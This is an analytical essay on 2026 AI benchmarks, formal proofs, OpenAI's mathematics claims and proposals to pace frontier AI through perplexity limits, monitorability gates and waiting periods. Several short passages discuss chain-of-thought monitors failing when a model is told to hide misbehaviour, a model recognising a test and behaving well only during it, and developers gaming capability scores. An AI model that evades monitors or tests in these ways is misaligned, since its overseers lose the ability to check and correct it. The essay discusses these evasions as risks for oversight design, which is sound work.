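The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary. These features made more difference to Astra's score than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

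OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that these are the settings its customers use.

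After this complaint, ARC Prize kept the Standard harness and labelled the two results separately, so readers can still compare Astra with earlier models under the original conditions. This seems the right way to handle a reasonable objection to a test, because replacing the harness would have changed the criterion to suit a developer that had done badly.

Astra's 62.7% can be compared directly with Sol's 7.8% because both models used the same harness, and Astra's score was about eight times as high. The 99.9% supports a different claim, that Astra can play these games almost perfectly when it has OpenAI's memory features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison makes the whole improvement look like the new model's, when part of it came from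 the harness.

Strands Agents, a project that makes software for AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the project's harness, compared with a verified score of 30.16%. ARC Prize has not verified the higher figure, which presumably comes from the public games, the only ones outsiders can use. If the figure is even roughly right, the harness might affect scores so much that a near-perfect score with a developer's chosen harness is poor evidence that one frontier model is better than another.

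OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, reaching the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But it added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

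ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so nobody can tell how much of a difference between scores is luck. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, a result odd enough to justify a second run. The foundation's policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every run in the table cost more, and ARC Prize published the costs without explaining the exception. Exceeding the cap probably did not affect the scores' accuracy, but a foundation that asks others to trust its written procedure should explain why it departed from it.

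### FrontierMath: errors in the test

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from several hundred original mathematics problems written by experts. The hardest ones, in Tier 4, can take a specialist days. A model may reason at length and run code, but it must submit a short program that returns its answer. The answer earns one point if it matches the official one and nothing if it doesn't. This leaves no room for lenient grading, but a correct answer earns nothing if the official one is wrong.

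Mathematicians reviewed every problem before Epoch AI used it. Epoch also had a random sample reviewed a second time and found that about one problem in twenty needed correction. That estimate proved far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags before Epoch published corrected scores.

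The new version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, and left 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

Some of those 147 errors may have been minor, and the earlier sample came from an earlier stage of the project, so 5% and 42% are not directly comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss. As in the software experiments, a plausible explanation is that a second mathematician finds the same things hard as the first, especially after reading the first one's solution. The AI-assisted review was a different kind of check, but it may also be biased. If an AI reviewer mainly finds errors when its own answer disagrees with the official one, it will find more of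 those that lower models' scores than of those that raise them.

Errors of the first kind also limit scores. If a third of the official answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only about 67%, and an observer might conclude that it could not solve the rest. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, quoting Epoch, reports that correcting the problems raised scores across the board but left the order of the models much the same. Epoch retested some notable older models on the corrected set and kept the first version available. Comparing an old score on the first version with a new score on the second will overstate progress.

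OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that role. Epoch said in a discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

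Before the June revision, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 non-public problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch kept the rest as a held-out test set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results don't show that access helped.

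OpenAI claims that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. The corrected tier has 41 non-public problems, so this figure is consistent with 40 correct answers. If OpenAI still has no more than 28 of those problems, at least 13 remain hidden from it, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. Memorized answers could not explain those solutions, so the held-out problems support OpenAI's claim more strongly than its verbal assurances could.

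A score this high leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Epoch announced a successor, FrontierMath Erdős, on 1 September. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, which a model must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The problems have no official answers that a developer could see or that Epoch could get wrong. Epoch states them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proofs.

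### What a Lean proof guarantees

To use Lean, an author writes exact definitions, then the statement to prove, then a proof in small steps. Each step must follow from the definitions, the axioms or earlier theorems by one of a fixed set of logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

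For example, an author might use Lean to check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. The first step adds two even numbers, 2k and 2m, to get 2k + 2m. The second rewrites this as 2(k + m). The third uses the fact that k + m is a whole number to conclude that the sum is even. If the author mistakenly writes 2(k − m) in the second step, Lean rejects that step.

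But suppose the author forgets the 2 and defines an even number as one that equals k for some whole number k. Every whole number is then "even", so Lean will accept a proof that 3 is even as well as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Both proofs are correct under the author's definition, but readers have a different definition in mind. So a reviewer still has to read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the author hasn't added an assumption or left a step marked as unfinished. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

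These points matter for OpenAI's most famous mathematical claim. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can. According to the paper, if a fluid starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth outside force, its speed can grow without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

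Much of the problem's difficulty comes from the requirement that the force be smooth, since an infinite force could trivially make the speed infinite. If the formal statement had left out this requirement, Lean would have accepted a proof of the trivial result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a flow with any outside force should count. It does count under the official description of the problem, which allows a smooth force in the two statements that OpenAI claims to have proved. The proof does not settle whether a fluid can break down without such a force, which many people would take to be the question.

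OpenAI formally checked its Navier-Stokes proof before announcing it. Its agents found the proof on 5 September after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, writes that this kind of formalisation was extremely tedious until very recently. The company first announced the result on a press call, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, complained that reporters had to take OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI published the paper and the Lean code soon afterwards.

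Two weeks later, mathematicians broadly agreed that the proof was correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Lean code compiled as expected, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but Gómez-Serrano and others found the 166-page paper almost unreadable, and James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

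Lean also cannot establish that a result is new or who deserves credit for it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* provided a Lean proof for every result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had announced that these problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. A similar mistake in October 2025 did more damage to OpenAI's claim. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. Checking these solutions in Lean would not have exposed the mistake, since they could all be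 correct.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by its unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the panel did not endorse the results.

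About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a formal proof and about 216 do not. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without a formal proof could be flawed.

The first flaws came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, which is a lower limit on the share with errors because nobody could have read most of the collection so quickly.

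Such an error is much easier to find when the author publishes the lemmas, the smaller results a proof depends on. This invented example has the same kind of fault. Suppose a paper claims that x² − 4x + 3 is always at least 1. Its first lemma rewrites the expression as (x − 2)² + 1, and its second states that a square is never negative. The conclusion follows from the two lemmas. A reader who tries x = 2 in the first lemma gets −1 from the original expression and +1 from the rewritten one, and can see that the + 1 should be − 1.

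The reader now also knows that the second lemma is sound and that the corrected first lemma proves a weaker theorem, that the expression is at least −1. Other papers that used the first lemma need repair or withdrawal, but any that used only the second are unaffected. A reader could also have refuted this theorem by trying a number, but research-level theorems can rarely be checked that way. OpenAI's withdrawals followed the same pattern, since the sign error affected all the papers that depended on the faulty step and no others. Checking that step in Lean before publication would have caught the error.

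Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI would have avoided the withdrawals by waiting another day if its own audit found the error. If outside experts found it, the error is a reason to let them see the work.

The remaining verdicts date from the first weeks after the release and are mostly provisional. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics. Experts will probably need months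 or years to confirm the most important of the results that lack a Lean proof.

### Waiting for a check or publishing with a warning

A company that publishes unchecked proofs leaves other people to check them. If an expert needed 40 hours for each of the 216 or so results without a Lean proof, the work would take about 8,600 hours, or nearly five years for one person working full time. Mathematicians would do most of it unpaid, and might have preferred to spend the time on something else. Each result took the model, on average, about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, so it could easily produce new manuscripts faster than reviewers could check them.

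A hasty announcement can also push other researchers to publish before they are ready. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had proved in August that the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes, can break down under a force. They had verified the proof in Lean but had not finished their written explanation, according to Scientific American. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's announcement forced him to publish before he was happy with the text. He also suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, which a Lean check cannot confirm or rule out. OpenAI denies having seen their work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

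But delay also does harm, particularly to other researchers, who may spend months on a problem that a company has already solved in private. Publication also lets specialists outside the company examine a proof, and they can repair it as well as reject it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI presented its model's answers to ten research-level problems as attempts, and warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. This warning lets readers use the work without mistaking it for an established result.

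Publishing a claim without its evidence is the worst choice. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems but didn't name them, so mathematicians could neither check the claim nor avoid duplicating the work. The October release was much better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI records each correction as a new version and keeps the old ones public, so readers can see what has changed since the first announcement.

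Publishing a mathematical result early, with its status clearly labelled, seems defensible because a wrong proof does little physical harm and others can correct it. The label should at least show separately whether Lean has accepted the proof and whether a mathematician has confirmed that the formal statement means what the announcement claims. Similarly, a benchmark score should appear with the harness and the version of the test. The case for waiting is stronger when a company uses the claim to sell a product or persuade a regulator, because buyers or regulators may act before a correction reaches them.

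Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model could not solve. The company has disclosed that it tried roughly 4,000 problems, but readers cannot calculate a success rate from the 372 families it released, because it selected them for their importance and a family may cover several problems. A list of every problem and its outcome would show where the model is weak and let mathematicians judge whether the published successes are typical.

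## The November 2026 proposals: shared limits and waiting periods

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 became much less useful once models approached perfect scores on them. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recommended measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining, which he expects to remain useful for longer. He also proposed that developers agree on a limit based on this and other measurements, and stay within it until they can monitor AI behaviour much better. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Altman backed the idea.

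Eight days later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman set out two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post on OpenAI's website. The first would limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may surpass human intelligence. Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. The second would set gates at successive capability thresholds, which developers could not pass until they had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability.

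On the same day, Anthropic's Amodei proposed a compulsory waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. Both plans are ways of "pacing the frontier", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. Under OpenAI's gate, developers would have to wait until they produced evidence, whereas Amodei's waiting period would normally end on a fixed date.

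### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity uses only the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and each p is the probability of one correct token. Perplexity is e^L. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.1, so L is (ln 10)/3, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

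OpenAI has tracked this number internally for years. The table shows the scores Pachocki published and one from Microsoft, along with the equivalent perplexities, calculated on the usual assumption that the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Make good use of written reasoning |
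| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | Microsoft compares its score with that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model |
| An OpenAI model that Pachocki does not name | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

The step from the mathematical model to the 0.68–0.70 window is 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear there and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also stresses that nobody could have predicted the scores at which the earlier abilities appeared. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, also said that nobody had predicted which capability would appear at which score, but he meant it as a criticism.

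Pachocki is particularly concerned that models could become as good at pretraining research as they recently became at mathematics. They could then find many improvements in a short time, perhaps as early as 2027. Each improvement would lower the log-perplexity of the next model, which might then find more. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. OpenAI's scores already improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and computing power, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models.

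### What the score misses

Log-perplexity measures only what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning can all make a system more capable without improving its score. Pachocki acknowledges this for written reasoning, and OpenAI's own graph shows that the unmeasured gains can be large. According to thezvi, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit somewhat below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could probably have built GPT-5.2 without reaching it.

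The score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, giving the whole text the same probability, but one uses tokens that average four bytes and the other uses tokens that average three. (One byte stores one ordinary letter.) The second model spreads the same total error over a third more tokens. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.76, the second has 0.76 × 3/4, or 0.57. Under a rule based on the raw number, the second model would be far beyond the 0.68–0.70 window, although it predicts the text no better than the first.

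Converting the scores to bits per byte solves this problem:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

The first model has 0.76 / (0.693 × 4), or about 0.274 bits per byte. The second has 0.57 / (0.693 × 3), which is also about 0.274. If both models had scored 0.76, the one with shorter tokens would have 0.366 bits per byte and would clearly be a worse predictor.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested this conversion when he published the score for MAI-2 Base. Microsoft did not need it because its model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set. Most comparisons between companies would be harder. Even the scores of OpenAI's own models may not be comparable, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer and the graph does not correct for the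 change, the later models are better than their scores indicate, and part of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is a measurement error.

Scores in bits per byte still depend on the choice of text. OpenAI's test set is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on these numbers itself, which is a good reason to believe the company takes them seriously. But he notes that predicting code is a poor measure of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The same could be true of a competitor's model trained on less code.

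Outsiders cannot check the scores because they do not have the test set. According to thezvi, OpenAI also concedes that it has little held-out data of this kind. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. Publishing the code would let outsiders repeat the test, but would also let developers train on it. An independent body could avoid this by keeping several private test sets, covering more than code, and running every developer's base model on them. Developers would have to trust that body with unreleased models, roughly as they already do with some outside evaluators.

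A shared limit would also give developers close to it an incentive to cheat by making their scores worse, whereas developers normally want their scores to look good. A developer could, for example, leave some code out of its training data so that its model did worse on OpenAI's test but continued to improve at other things. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the remaining computing power for reinforcement learning. Anyone enforcing the limit would therefore have to examine how the model was trained as well as how it scored.

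Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Even a perfect model could not predict all of a text, and log-perplexity is the sum of this unavoidable part and the model's avoidable error. If the unavoidable part of OpenAI's test set were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.76 to 0.68 would have halved its avoidable error, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the unavoidable part were 0.30, the same improvement would have removed only about a sixth of the avoidable error. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

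### Why supporters would use it anyway

Most of these objections are more serious if log-perplexity is the only measure than if it is one of several. Altman and Brockman want to use it alongside other evaluations, and Pachocki's limits would also rest on other measurements. The obvious alternative is the amount of computing power used in training, which American and European laws already use as a criterion for which models they cover. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, thinks log-perplexity is a much better basis for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a developer found a way to train a much better model with the same number of operations, log-perplexity would reflect the improvement even though the amount of computing power had not changed.

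Measuring log-perplexity also does not require anyone to foresee a particular danger. The developers' existing capability thresholds are each tied to a specific danger, and evaluators have to invent a test for it. A new kind of danger would have no test, but a model capable of it might still have an unusually low log-perplexity. This helps when the developer does not know what the next model will be able to do. However, the score does not indicate which safeguard the model needs.

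A developer can also measure log-perplexity during pretraining, long before the model is ready for behavioural tests, and could stop the run as the score approached the limit. This measurement would probably also be harder for a model to manipulate than a behavioural test, because the evaluator reads the model's probabilities directly instead of asking it to perform a task.

Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits and hoped that other companies would publish their scores. thezvi agrees, and responds to the problem of comparing scores between companies by arguing that the change from one model to the next within a single company matters most at first. That is a good argument for publishing the scores now, but it doesn't yet support a shared limit, because developers would have to know that a score of 0.70 meant roughly the same thing at different companies.

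A gate that combines log-perplexity with other tests needs a rule for when a model counts as past the threshold. If all the measures must show it, a developer can avoid the threshold by keeping any one of them on the safe side. If one measure is enough, the gate is harder to avoid but will stop more safe models. Neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman choose between these rules.

### A limit without a number

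Pachocki wants an industry standard that specifies a first limit and "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it". He has not proposed either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. He expects new abilities in the 0.68–0.70 window, but does not say whether developers should stop at 0.70 or at a higher score to leave a buffer. The later post from Altman and Brockman doesn't provide these details either.

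His essay proposes two gates without clearly separating them. The first applies to use. Developers would need shared standards for evaluating a model in the new window, and for attacking its safety case, by the time they first use it. The second applies to development. Developers would promise not to cross the common limits until their monitoring had reached a milestone. The first gate would let a developer finish training a model and then look for evidence that it was safe, while the second would require the developer to stop earlier, before there was a model for anyone to study or steal.

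His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Whether a given successor is good enough depends on the test. If monitors had to catch 95% of planted misbehaviour, they might pass easily when the evaluator does not tell the model to hide anything, but fail when the evaluator does, as GPT-6 Astra's monitors usually did. The criterion would also have to limit false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every action would catch all misbehaviour and be useless.

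Monitorability is still a sensible first requirement, because evaluators learn less from most other tests when they cannot tell what a model is doing or why. But even a highly monitorable model may be dangerous if it can do damage before anyone responds, or if a user obtains a copy and turns the monitors off.

Nobody has decided who would judge the evidence or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that careful developers are not at a competitive disadvantage, and they accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. Both points make an outside judge more important, because if each developer judged its own monitors, the one with the most generous interpretation would gain the advantage that common standards should prevent. Competitors who agree to restrict their products may also need legal protection. NDTV Profit's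 *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei has suggested limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety.

At first, no other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Microsoft then published its score and promised to keep sharing its pretraining progress. Suleyman called this a step towards better coordination on pacing but did not commit Microsoft to a limit.

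Anthropic has not published equivalent scores. Nathan Calvin, who wants it to, suspects that they appear in the unredacted version of METR's report on the company, but he has no inside information. thezvi also wants Anthropic to publish them, but points out that it had just sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive "quiet period" until 14 December. If the quiet period is the reason, Anthropic could publish its scores soon after it ends. thezvi adds that Anthropic prefers capability tests to perplexity but has not named a specific alternative.

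### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day rule

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law and described what Anthropic had done without one. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might continue.

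Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress in January. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

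Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. The company now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access, and it is reviewing its training environments and pretraining data.

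Small-scale research continued during the delay. A six-week delay therefore probably slows progress by less than six weeks, because researchers can use the time to improve their methods and then train a better model in January. Moving capable people away from that research may slow progress more than the new start date does.

The delay was entirely voluntary, since in February Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone. But the company has not published a criterion for starting in January, such as a security test that the new systems must pass, so only Anthropic can tell whether it should start.

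Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it may still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the period. He sees it as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, which would involve no humans. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called such self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

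Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând* reports that Anthropic's prospectus for investors describes each version of Claude as directly speeding up the development of the next. According to the same document, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. If so, 14 days without the newest model is a real restriction, though staff can still use the previous one.

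### A fixed wait compared with a test

Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, on every frontier developer. The wait would apply to models much more capable than their predecessors, with the same kind of exemption for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it.

An invented timeline shows how such a wait works. Suppose a developer finishes model A on day 0. It can then build model B in 60 days with A's help, C in 40 days with B's help, and D in 20 days with C's help. For simplicity, the developer makes no progress on the next model during a wait. The last column replaces the wait with a test that each model must pass before it can help build the next. Model A passes after 10 days, model B fails at first and passes after 120 days of repairs, and model C never passes.

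| Model finished | No rule | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| B | Day 60 | Day 74 | Day 120 | Day 70 |
| C | Day 100 | Day 128 | Day 220 | Day 230 |
| D | Day 120 | Day 162 | Day 300 | Never |

Under either waiting period, C helps to build D even if C is dangerous, because the wait ends whether or not anyone has found the problem. The test delays A for less time than the 60-day wait does, holds B until the developer has repaired it, and stops C. A test can therefore burden a sound model less than a waiting period does, and a faulty model much more.

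These results assume that the test works. If C recognised the test, behaved well only while it lasted, and also passed after 10 days, the last column would show D on about day 260. A model cannot shorten a wait by behaving well. The wait also gives people time to look for faults that no existing test covers, although the rule does not require them to look.

The effect of a wait grows as research speeds up. In the example, a 14-day wait adds less than a quarter to the time needed to build B, but 70% to the time needed to build D. Even if AI cut building time to almost nothing, a 14-day wait would limit a series of models, each helping to build the next, to at most 26 a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to about four to six. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

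When the wait starts matters for this purpose, because developers can use a model before its training has finished. A legal waiting period would therefore have to cover unfinished versions too. Otherwise a company could get two months of useful work from a model, complete its training, and only then begin to wait.

The 14-day period seems too short for a thorough examination. An eleven-week study like METR's at Anthropic would fit within 90 days but not 60. The legal wait would also affect the pace of development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, 48 days later. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ended, and not every new model would be a large enough advance to trigger the rule, but 60 to 90 days is long by present standards.

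Amodei's full proposal combines the waiting period with tests. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. They could also block a model that had passed a capability threshold without an equivalent improvement in safety. Amodei proposes no threshold values himself and would leave them to an agency such as CAISI, so his plan is about as incomplete as OpenAI's on this point.

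Under this arrangement, the wait would still end automatically unless the agency acted. The agency would need staff who could recognise a problem within 60 to 90 days and defend their decision to extend the wait. If it were short of staff, models would go ahead by default, much as they would under OpenAI's federal blueprint if CAISI missed its deadline. A rule that kept the newest model out of capabilities research until the agency approved it would put the burden of proof on the developer, but it would also let an overworked or hostile agency delay a sound model indefinitely.

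### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by a software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for training to begin.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did move the date. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. The commentary accepts that something probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It cites the prospectus to argue that the November announcement was not news, and that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a business risk and to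 the public as leadership on safety. Both descriptions could be accurate. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible, but doesn't show exactly how long it lasted or what Anthropic achieved with it.

The 14-day rule is harder to check because it depends on the purpose of the work. Suppose Anthropic asks a new model to find flaws in a reinforcement learning environment that reward cheating. Removing them is safety work because it should make the next model more honest. It may also make that model better at the tasks, because training no longer rewards wrong answers. A researcher could truthfully call this safety work or capabilities work, and the company has an interest in defining safety broadly.

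Amodei answers that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. The commentary objects that he does not describe anyone checking the 14-day period, keeping a record of the jobs that used the new model, or publishing that record. It also cites his warning against treating self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". He was arguing for a law, but the warning applies equally to Anthropic's voluntary rule.

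METR's team inside Anthropic is well placed to provide such a check. Anthropic could log every job that used a restricted model, with its stated purpose, and let METR choose some to examine. If 5% of the jobs were capabilities work labelled as safety work, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The log would have to be complete, and the evaluators would still have to recognise the mislabelled work. The start of pretraining should be easier to verify, because a large run uses a lot of computing power for a long time.

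OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. Outsiders can't recalculate its published scores, and they couldn't tell whether a company had stopped a run at 0.70 or privately continued to 0.68. Embedded evaluators could check this too, but only at companies that admit them.

### Reactions to Amodei's law

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that the plan depends too heavily on the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also thought that rules written around companies with large legal teams would keep others out. Amodei would apply the law only to developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies. But a new company that caught up with the leaders would have to bear the cost of tests, embedded evaluators and waiting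 periods with much less money.

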